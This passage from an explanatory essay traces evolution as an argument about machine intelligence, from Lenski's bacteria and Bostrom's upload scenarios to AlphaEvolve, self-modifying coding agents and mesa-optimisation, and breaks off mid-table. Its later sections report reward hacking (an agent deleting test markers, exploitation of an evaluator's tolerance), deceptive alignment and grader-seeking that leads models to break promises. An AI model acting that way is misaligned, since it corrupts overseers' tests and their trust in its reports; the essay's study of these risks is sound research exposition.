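The mutation was probably slightly useful at the start, but other mutations improved growth on glucose far more, and bacteria with those would have outcompeted the first citrate users. Later, some of the lineage's adaptations made the active gene harmful. By generation 29,000 it was useful again, and few better mutations remained to compete with it. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* attributes the renewed benefit to the bacteria's adaptation to acetate, a waste product that they also eat. When citrate is the only food, the active gene is useful whatever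 other mutations the bacteria have, because they cannot grow without it.

History therefore mattered under weak selection, and strong selection could override it. The experiment also gives some support to each side of the older debate. All twelve populations became fitter than their ancestor, often through mutations in the same genes, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate, the largest food supply. In *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment*, Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues (2020) kept citrate users from that population on citrate alone for 2,500 generations. The bacteria adapted, but many cells died and some populations seemed to become less fit. An experiment on twelve populations of one species cannot show whether eyes or intelligence would evolve again over 500 million years.

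### Why a good record does not guarantee a good future

Evolution has so far produced increasingly complex beings, some of them conscious and able to reason. Bostrom gives two objections to concluding from this that evolution will probably keep going in a good direction, a view he calls "Panglossian."

First, the good record may be due to luck. Suppose life dies out before producing intelligence on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it begins. Everyone who can think about the matter would live on one of the others and see a past in which life kept advancing. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded. The existence of humans is therefore not evidence that intelligence was likely to evolve. The intelligence of crows is better evidence, since humans could have existed without it.

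Bostrom's second objection is that complexity could keep rising but stop producing anything good. Setting aside sudden extinction, he describes two scenarios in which this happens. Both involve "uploads", which are self-copying computer simulations of human brains.

In the first scenario, uploads find it efficient to buy abilities from companies. One company's module does their arithmetic, another puts their thoughts into words, and eventually a third makes their decisions. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves lose out to more efficient competitors. The resulting society could be richer and more complex than any today, but it might contain no conscious beings.

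In the second scenario, the workers are conscious but do only repetitive work. People enjoy music, friendship and play because the tendencies behind these pleasures helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. These tendencies may not help in a different economy.

People can afford such pleasures today partly because they have far fewer children than they could support, which has let economies grow faster than populations. Uploads could remove this limit on population growth. If an upload and all its copies each made one new copy every week, there would be about 4.5 quadrillion of them after a year. No economy could keep up, and income per copy would fall towards the minimum needed to keep running.

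Bostrom doubts that art and humour would still survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because uploads would not need to attract mates and an auditor might be able to inspect their abilities directly. Some forms of showing off, such as destroying one's own wealth, are not worth preserving anyway.

### The case for global coordination

Bostrom considers two ways to protect what people value, one of which is to stop harmful variants from arising. Exact copying could prevent random mutations, but minds would still change as they learned and exchanged modules. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to make more copies of themselves, so selection would already have variation to act on.

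The other is to change which traits succeed. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain conscious and enjoy their lives. Bostrom does not expect private spending to be enough, because more productive competitors might seize other people's property, values might drift over time, and individuals might leave others to pay for preserving a worthwhile way of life.

A single country that adopted such a policy would grow more slowly than its rivals. Suppose societies that protect leisure start with 99 per cent of the world's wealth and grow by 0.5 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 1.5 per cent. After 1,000 years, the protective societies will be nearly 150 times richer than at the start but hold only about 0.5 per cent of the world's wealth. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single highest decision-making power, could control evolution.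 It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a shared moral code that could enforce itself.

This conclusion depends on how much a shrinking share matters. The slower societies may flourish indefinitely if they can defend what they have. Bostrom replies that they might not be able to, and that even if they could, their competitors would take resources, including those in space, that could have supported more good lives. The second reply assumes that missing out on those additional lives would be a disaster, which people who care mainly about existing lives may reject.

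### Whether selection would be strong or fast enough

Biological selection would take a long time to produce Bostrom's scenarios. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a preference for large families that gives them 20 per cent more children than average, and all their children inherit it. The preference would take about 25 generations, or 700 years, to spread to half the population. It would die out if half the children in each generation abandoned it.

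Bostrom (2009) argues that cultural evolution could be faster than biological evolution, citing the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control. At nine children per woman, such a group would more than double each generation even if half the children left. But Hutterite families have since become much smaller, which illustrates how a culture can change before selection has much effect. Uploads support Bostrom's argument better, because 25 generations of weekly copying would take less than six months.

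However, fast copying is not enough unless consciousness and enjoyment also make an agent less competitive. Bostrom admits that abilities may work best when bundled much as they are in a human mind. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, likewise considers that people may be unable to become mindless outsourcers. Nobody knows whether unconscious modules could do everything a conscious mind does, so the first scenario may be impossible.

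A less efficient type may also survive alongside a more efficient one. In Lenski's experiment, bacteria that could not use citrate were still present 7,000 generations after the citrate users became dominant. Intelligent agents could also survive by forming alliances. Bostrom suggests that some agents who value leisure might join the winning side in a conflict and secure permanent protection, although he regards this as a risky and wasteful way to reach something like a singleton.

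Bostrom says he does not know whether either scenario is the likely outcome, and he warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. That risk is hard to separate from the proposal, because the lack of rivals that would protect a singleton's good policies would also protect an oppressive regime from being overthrown.

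## Whether evolution shows that machine intelligence can be built

Bostrom's scenarios assume that people can one day run minds on computers. One of the older arguments that intelligent machines can be built is that evolution produced human brains without any plan or understanding of how brains work, so engineers should be able to produce intelligence too.

### From Moravec to Chalmers

The roboticist Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects had proved that heavy things can fly long before anyone built an aeroplane, and engineers then overtook them within a few decades. Moravec thought the same held for anything that has evolved: designing something equally good cannot be impossibly hard. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the argument into steps:

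1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce it artificially before long.
3. Therefore, unless something prevents them, people will produce it before long.

By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. The exceptions cover events such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build such machines.

Human brains show that matter can be arranged into something intelligent. One case is enough to show this, however unlikely it was and whether or not selection generally favours complex brains. But the second step claims more than possibility, and Chalmers noted that someone could resist it by saying that evolution had needed an enormous amount of luck.

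Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, state the missing assumption that producing intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution. They then distinguish two ways to complete the argument, in which engineers might either solve the problem by insight or run a simulated evolution on fast enough computers. Relying on insight assumes that it can make up for evolution's much larger number of trials, which one rough estimate puts at between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms. The history of flight gives this assumption some support, but it is only one case.

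Moravec thought that computers were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, and that engineers could close this gap in ten years. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) replied that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough for machine intelligence with the ideas of the day, and that existing computers might be enough with better ideas.

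### Why every observer finds that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom argue that any simple inference from human evolution to the feasibility of AI is undermined by the fact that observers exist only where intelligence has evolved. Bostrom makes a similar point in his argument about life's good record.

Suppose that life has begun on 10^20 planets, and that two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. On the easy hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, which gives 10^19 civilisations. On the hard hypothesis, it evolves on one in 10^12, which gives 100 million. In both cases, every civilisation would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet.

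If an outsider picked a planet with life at random and found intelligence there, the easy hypothesis would become 10^11 times as likely as the hard one. But humans did not pick Earth at random, and philosophers disagree about how to account for this. Two rules are widely used.

Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were chosen at random from all observers. In the example, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever hypothesis is true, so this discovery leaves the odds even.

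Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. If civilisations are about equally large, the easy hypothesis has 10^11 times as many observers, so it becomes 10^11 times as likely. The outsider would reach the same answer.

Self-sampling gives even odds only if there are many planets. If life had begun on only 1,000, the hard hypothesis would give a one-in-a-billion chance that any observers existed at all. The existence of even one civilisation would then be strong evidence for the easy hypothesis. Self-sampling can also give different answers depending on who counts as an observer, and there is no agreed way to decide that.

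More awkwardly, self-indication means that biological evidence hardly matters. If biologists discovered something a million times more likely under the hard hypothesis than under the easy one, the easy hypothesis would still be 100,000 times as likely as the hard one. The rule also makes it certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, as long as the initial probability of this was above zero. Someone who accepts these consequences can regard the evolutionary argument as safe from the luck objection. Others need evidence that would look different if intelligence were hard to evolve.

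### Problem-solving in octopuses, crows and elephants

Self-sampling does allow people to learn from traits that their own existence did not require. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, if echolocation evolves either on 1 per cent of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. Intelligence in animals outside the human line provides the same kind of evidence.

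The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems of their own. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus repeatedly probes a corked fishbowl containing a lobster, retreats to its den, then returns and pulls out the cork. The human line separated from that of elephants about 100 million years ago and from that of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

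The brains of these animals are also built differently. According to AI Impacts, a research group, in both birds and primates about 80 per cent of the brain is a structure that evolved after the two lines separated. The group suggests, more speculatively, that workable brain designs may be fairly easy to find once an animal has enough neurons.

This is good evidence against any extremely unlikely step between the first simple nervous systems and a crow's brain. But luck could still have mattered at two points, as Shulman notes in slides on the subject. The worm-like ancestor may have had an unusually promising kind of nervous system, which all these animals inherited. Or the step from a crow's or chimpanzee's abilities to a human's may be the hard one. Only one surviving species has taken that step, although the first to do so may have kept others from following by taking over their niche.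 The other animals' brains may also be impossible to scale up, just as a chess program that beats every human cannot easily learn to do anything else.

### The timing of hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the date of human evolution that intelligence is rare. The time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so one is probably much longer than the other. If evolution typically needed much less time, humans should have appeared early in Earth's history. Instead they appeared after about 4.5 billion years, with perhaps one billion habitable years left. Carter concluded that evolution typically needs far longer than a planet stays habitable, and that intelligence evolved in time on Earth by luck.

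Carter attributed the long wait to a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. Shulman and Bostrom explain the consequences with an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Nearly everyone fails, but in a successful attempt the three hardest locks might take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would take about as long as these in a successful attempt, because anyone who spent much longer on it would run out of time.

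Hard steps on a lucky planet should therefore be spread fairly evenly, with about as much time left after the last step as between any two. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of the last of n hard steps as n/(n + 1) of the habitable period. Carter first assumed that Earth would stay habitable for 10 billion years, which put the appearance of humans near the halfway point and fitted a single hard step. Newer estimates of five to six billion years put it about 80 per cent of the way through, which fits four steps. Carter later reconsidered the number of steps in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

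There cannot have been very many hard steps. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n, so if there were seven, only about 21 per cent (0.8^7) of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. If there were 100, only about two in 10 billion would have. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the 6 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

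That limits the number of hard steps, but not their difficulty. A single step could account for all the improbability in the one-in-10^12 hypothesis. The implications for AI depend on which step it was. If it was the origin of life, intelligence would be extremely rare in the universe, but AI would be no harder to build, since a computer does not need living cells.

The same applies to the absence of visible alien civilisations. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) recounts how Hanson listed nine steps from lifeless matter to the colonisation of space and argued from this absence that at least one of them must be very unlikely. This "Great Filter" may come long before the first brain or after the first radio telescope.

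Some kinds of luck would also be undetectable from the timing. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but only one design in a billion can ever support human-level intelligence, and the first design to appear always shuts out the rest. Very few planets would produce observers, but the history of those that did would look ordinary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that neither Carter's model nor Hanson's can detect dead ends like this.

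### The case that there were no hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that humans appeared late because Earth could not support them earlier. People cannot live permanently with less than about 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably exceeded that for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of Earth's history. Complex cells and animals also needed oxygen, though much less of it. If life changed the atmosphere at a fairly predictable pace, luck is not needed to explain why humans took so long to appear.

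Researchers usually identify hard steps by looking for events that happened only once. The five most popular candidates are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of humans. Mills and colleagues give reasons why an event might look unique without being improbable. The first lineage to evolve something may crowd out later ones or destroy the conditions that made it possible. Other lineages may also have evolved it and died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired photosynthetic structures from bacteria about 100 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that only the ancestors of plants had done this, more than a billion years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody today would recognise them as a second case.

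Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays and includes them in the formula for the expected date of the last step. If the delays add up to Δ, that date becomes (n × t + Δ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of hard steps and t is the habitable period. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls from four hard steps to two or three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

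Astronomers may be able to test the two views. If they find oxygen together with methane in the atmospheres of many Earth-like planets, photosynthesis was probably not a hard step. But that would reveal little about brains, which matter more for AI. Oxygen also doesn't explain well why human intelligence appeared when it did, since Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years. Mills and colleagues point out that many animals have components of human intelligence, such as tool use and problem-solving, so the last step may have been a difference of degree. Whether that step was hard is still disputed, and the evolutionary argument depends most on this question.

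### How much computation evolution used

Even if intelligence was not hard to evolve, simulating its evolution might be far too slow. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2012 how fast a computer would have to be to repeat that evolution in one year. They counted only nervous systems, since engineers with electricity do not have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They assumed about 10^19 insects, each with the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons, and multiplied this by ten to include other animals. Simulating one neuron takes between about one and 10^10 operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulation is.

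They concluded that a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year. The fastest computer at the time could perform 10^16. Their inputs give a lower end of about 10^34, because they assume 10^25 neurons, each needing at least one operation per second, and the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.

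In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computation in all the nervous systems alive at one time, about 10^25 operations per second, for a total of 10^41 operations. This "evolution anchor" was one of six biological comparisons in the forecast and served as a rough upper limit. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, notes that Cotra gave it a weight of only 10 per cent, and objects that it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this problem and thought a simple artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

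For comparison, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The table converts Shulman and Bostrom's published speeds into one-year totals.

| | Total operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 1 |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's low figure | 3 × 10^38 | 600 billion times |
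| Evolution, Cotra | 10^41 | 200 trillion times |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's high figure | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 times |

Developers do not publish figures for every model, but even an undisclosed run 1,000 times larger would use far less computation than any of these estimates. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continues, which limits on money and electricity may prevent, a run as large as Cotra's figure would be about 20 years away.

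### What the systems of 2026 settle

Existing AI systems show that machines can reach a high level in many intellectual fields, so this no longer has to be inferred from evolution. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on an index that combines many tests of ability, with a record score in mathematics, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead of it in software engineering. Developers built such systems without simulating evolution. They train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its connections in the direction that improves its results, a far more directed search than random mutation.

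Moravec was therefore right that the problem was not impossibly hard, but wrong about the timing. In the 1990s, supercomputers became a million times faster than Moravec's machine, decades before systems like these existed, so the 1976 critic was right that speed alone would not be enough. Shulman and Bostrom had said that clever engineering might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude compared with natural selection, and that nobody could tell which. A training run the size of Grok 4's used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's estimate for evolution.

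However, this does not measure how inefficient evolution was, because the engineers could use the products of an intelligence that had already evolved. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text written by people. The models' success would be no more surprising if intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^12 than if it evolves on one in ten.

Repeating evolution in a computer would produce intelligence only if selection favoured it at each stage, which it seldom does in nature. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that horseshoe crabs have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* with little change and nothing like general intelligence. Large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature, and learning is worth less to an animal that will probably die young.

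Engineers could avoid some of this waste by rewarding intelligence directly, but they would also have to reward the stages that lead to it. In Avida, the hardest logic function never evolved when it was the only one that earned a reward. Nobody knows which series of rewards would lead from a simple program to a mind like a human's.

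## Designing artificial systems by variation and selection

Engineers have used variation and selection to design systems since the 1960s, mostly for problems far smaller than building a mind. They choose the score that determines which designs survive, so they need a way to measure what they want.

### An evolutionary algorithm, step by step

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs, makes altered copies of them, and uses a score to decide which copies to keep. The simulation that Potter ran without recombination is a simple case. Each of its 100 creatures is a row of 200 ones and zeros, and a creature's score is its number of ones. The program starts with random rows and repeats three steps:

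1. Each creature produces two children, which are copies of it.
2. Each digit of each child has a 0.2 per cent chance of flipping.
3. The program keeps the 100 children with the highest scores and discards everything else.

Suppose every creature already has 190 ones, so 19 in 20 flips are harmful. About two-thirds of the 200 children are then exact copies of their parents, and only about three score higher. The average score still rises because the program keeps those three and copies them. If flips are much more common, the harmful ones cancel the improvements and the average score levels off below 200.

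An engineer could design an antenna this way by replacing the digits with the lengths and angles of its wires, and the count of ones with a simulation of how well it transmits. The engineer needs to know how to test an antenna, but not what makes one good.

### Whether training a neural network is cumulative selection

Developers train neural networks by a different method, gradient descent, which calculates how to change the network instead of guessing. The network's behaviour depends on a set of numbers, its parameters, and a "loss" measures how wrong its outputs are. If s stands for the parameters and L for the loss, each step is

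s → s − η∇L.

The gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way. The learning rate, η, sets how far it goes. Suppose the only parameter is s, the loss is (s − 3)², and η is 0.1. Starting from 0, s moves to 0.6 and then to 1.08, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 with each step.

With one parameter, guessing would work nearly as well as gradient descent, since half of all random changes go the right way. But with d parameters, a random step typically moves only about 1/√d as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it moves backwards. With a million parameters, that fraction is about a thousandth. Gradient descent, however, requires the loss to change smoothly as the parameters change. Replacing one line of a program with another has no gradient, so evolutionary algorithms remain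 useful for such changes.

Rudy Arthur argues that gradient descent meets all three conditions for cumulative selection. Each step uses a random sample of the training data, so the changes are partly random. A network with a large loss usually has a large gradient and changes quickly, while one near the optimum changes slowly and so persists longer. Because the learning rate is small, each state of the network resembles the one before. Arthur accepts that the gradient biases the changes, but argues that selective breeding is also biased and still meets Lewontin's conditions.

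The comparison between gradient descent and breeding is not very convincing. Breeders choose which animals mate but not which mutations the animals carry, whereas a gradient specifies the change itself. Gradient descent therefore mostly lacks variation that arises regardless of its usefulness. In both processes, each step builds on earlier ones. This explains how both reach results that random guessing would never find, but it does not show that other facts about evolution apply to neural networks.

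Reinforcement learning is closer to selection. The model attempts a task several times, with some randomness in what it does, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that as the steps become very small, some standard learning rules turn into the replicator equation, which biologists use for populations. If an action has probability x and reward r, and the average reward is r̄, its probability changes at the rate

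dx/dt = x(r − r̄).

For two actions whose rewards differ by s, this becomes s × x(1 − x), the same formula as for the spread of long beaks among finches. Here the competing variants are the actions of a single learner instead of the members of a population. An action that the learner never tries has x = 0, so it cannot spread, even if it would have earned a high reward.

### Building circuits out of circuits

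Changing one digit at a time is a slow way to build something with many parts. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006), the economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak let a program combine whole components. The program started with NAND, a logic gate that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It also had a list of needs, which were useful functions for a circuit, from AND and OR up to adding long binary numbers.

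At each step, the program wired together a few randomly chosen components. If the result met a need better than any existing circuit, or equally well with fewer parts, the program saved it as a new component for later circuits. Potter recounts that this process produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder and an AND gate with 12 inputs.

A 4-bit adder has eight inputs and five outputs. About 10^385 (2^1280) functions have that many inputs and outputs, and only one of them adds correctly. The program could find it because simpler adders were also on the list. Adding one pair of digits and a carried digit takes nine NAND gates, so a 4-bit adder built from scratch takes 36. With the one-digit adder already saved, the program only had to wire four parts together.

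When Arthur and Polak removed the intermediate needs, the complex circuits no longer appeared. The program could still produce a one-digit adder by chance, but it didn't save the adder because no need called for one, so every attempt had to start again from much simpler parts. Similarly, the hardest function in Avida did not evolve when it was the only one rewarded.

The program kept the smaller of two circuits that did the same job, so selection did not favour complexity as such. Circuits became complex only because some of the needs people had chosen were demanding. Once the program had met every need, it could only make its circuits smaller. Potter adds that engineers do not combine parts at random, and that randomness in such simulations tests how hard a technology is to reach under different conditions.

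### Language models as a source of variation

Random changes to the text of a computer program usually stop it from working. In 2022, Joel Lehman and colleagues reduced this problem by having a language model trained on code propose the changes. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the model in such a system as an intelligent mutation operator. The model proposes edits that seem likely to help, so the changes are no longer random in the biological sense, but a test still decides which ones are kept.

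Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) is the best-known system of this kind. A user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), language models then alter some of the better programs in the population, and the evaluator acts as the fitness function. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system keeps its population from filling up with near-copies of one good program. It can divide the population into "islands" that evolve mostly apart. It can also group programs by features such as length and keep the best in each group, so long programs compete only with other long programs.

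AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity. In a later test on 67 mathematical problems, it improved on the best known result for several but only matched it for most, in some cases perhaps because no better result exists.

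Other groups have reproduced much of this with openly available tools. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. It also outperformed two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine problems with the same computing budgets. The comparison with AlphaEvolve is less exact because it relies on published scores rather than new runs with equal budgets.

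People still do much of the work in these searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed experts who used AlphaEvolve and found that they spent many months discovering which constraints and scores, the equivalent of the environment in biological evolution, would lead it to valid solutions.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are extremely hard to find. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces proof with testing. It uses coding agents, which are programs that give a language model tools and instructions for writing software. Each agent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, and benchmark tests measure the new agent's performance.

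Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The system keeps an archive of working agents, including mediocre ones, and any of them can become a parent. Keeping the weaker agents mattered because some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents. A version that always built on the latest agent did much worse.

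The underlying language model never changed, which probably limited how far the agents could improve. Newer models released in 2025 solved more than 70 per cent of SWE-bench's problems with much simpler agents, so replacing the model helped more than evolving the code around it. The 80 rounds were also too few to show where the gains would have levelled off.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. An agent with a high score may produce weak descendants, much as a well-adapted animal may have little room to evolve further. In a test on 60 software tasks, the starting agent solved 24, the best agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 32, and the best from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 34. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less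 than half the processor time, a clearer advantage than solving two more tasks.

In both systems, people fixed the rules of the search. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or maintained its archive. Hyperagents, a 2026 system from some of the same researchers, also lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports gains from this in several kinds of task. Such a system could in principle become better at improving itself, but people still choose the tests, and a set of tests has a maximum score.

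### Why a fixed score ends the search

A search with a fixed score can end at the maximum, but it often ends sooner. The designs may get stuck on a local peak, as populations do, or find a way to score highly without doing what the designer wanted. The mathematician Terence Tao described a case from the work on the 67 problems in which AlphaEvolve had to arrange points so that certain distances were equal. The evaluator allowed for tiny rounding errors, and the system put many of the points so close together that the differences between the distances fell within that allowance. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an agent that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool results by removing the markers that the test used to detect them.

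Research on open-ended evolution looks for ways to keep variation and selection producing new results. The field grew out of artificial life, which tries to reproduce in computers the apparently endless novelty of biological evolution. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues defined a system as open-ended, relative to an observer, if its products keep surprising that observer but studying earlier products still helps the observer predict later ones. Random noise fails the second requirement because nobody gets better at predicting it.

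One proposal is to stop rewarding progress towards the goal. In 2011 Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with many dead ends. Rewarding robots for finishing close to the exit solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs, because the robots that got closest were in a dead end. Rewarding them for finishing somewhere new, a method called novelty search, solved it in 39. But the maze was small, so it had few new places to go. When the researchers removed its outer wall, robots could keep finding new places by wandering away, and novelty search rarely reached the exit.

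Another proposal is to let the problems evolve too. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with simulated walkers. POET keeps only new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tries walkers from one course on the others. Some of the resulting walkers could cross courses that the researchers could not solve by training a walker on them directly. The easier courses served as stepping stones, as the intermediate needs did for Arthur and Polak, but the researchers did not have to list the courses in advance. POET could vary only a few features of the ground, such as gaps and stumps, which limited what it could produce.

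More recent systems use a language model to pick out interesting new tasks. This gives them a far wider range, but the model's criteria for what is interesting come from human writing. It is also hard to show that any system is open-ended, since a run that is still producing novelty when it stops might have levelled off soon afterwards.

### Whether selection can produce a system with its own aims

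A design can exploit a loophole without wanting anything. The agent that removed the test's markers may just have been the variant that scored best. But selection did produce humans, who make plans and pursue aims that differ from what selection favoured. Evolution favoured traits that left more descendants, yet people use contraception and devote their lives to music or science.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that machine learning could produce optimisers, as evolution did with humans. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent searches for good parameters, and if the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective only has to produce good results during training,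 so it may differ from the one the developers used. Most organisms are not optimisers in this sense. Plants, for example, carry out responses that evolution has already tested, but humans search for new ways to get what they want.

The most worrying case is what Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. A system that understood it was in training, and cared about what happened afterwards, might follow its developers' wishes only to avoid being changed.

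A standard example of mismatched objectives comes from 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Gradient descent can therefore produce behaviour that fits the training reward but not the designers' purpose. The experiment does not show that the agent planned anything, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

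Critics reply that human evolution is a poor guide to gradient descent. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope pointed out that evolution selects genomes, which build a brain and its basic rewards, while people acquire most of their aims by learning. During that learning, no child is rewarded for their expected number of descendants. Gradient descent instead directly adjusts the parameters that produce the network's behaviour. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could hardly have made them want it, whereas a language model already has concepts such as honesty before developers try to train it to be honest.

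This objection weakens the human case as evidence of how likely a mismatch is. The underlying problem remains, because gradient descent changes a network only in response to its scored outputs. If two aims lead to the same outputs throughout training, they receive the same score, although one may be easier for the network to learn. The point about concepts also supports the concern as well as the objection, because a language model can represent both what honesty is and the fact that it is being graded.

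### Which traits spread during reinforcement learning

Biologists have a formula for how selection changes traits, including traits that it does not favour directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the same formula, the Price equation, applies to reinforcement learning. Give every possible response a trait score s, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the response's probability. If each response's trait score stays fixed, the average level of the trait changes by

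ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose a model follows a user's hint in 40 per cent of its answers. Those answers are right 60 per cent of the time, and its other answers are right 20 per cent of the time. A training step makes every right answer 1.32 times as likely and every wrong answer 0.82 times as likely. The share of answers that follow the hint rises to 44.8 per cent, although the training step did not directly reward following hints.

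Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The Price equation closely tracked the change. However, it describes how a trait spread over a given step using the probabilities after that step, so it is poorly suited to predicting before training whether a trait will spread.

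In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research develop a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader will reward and doing it.

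A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 training steps. With one environment, all of them can improve skills specific to it. Split evenly across 1,000 environments, they give each only ten steps, but a habit that helps in every environment can still benefit from all 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues argued similarly in 2019 that varied tasks might favour general internal search. The advantage depends on how well the habit carries over between environments, and useful general skills such as arithmetic would also benefit from variety.

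*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training. A model that seeks its grader's approval usually behaves identically to one that follows its developers' intentions. To distinguish them, the researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of made-up documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. The copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

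| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
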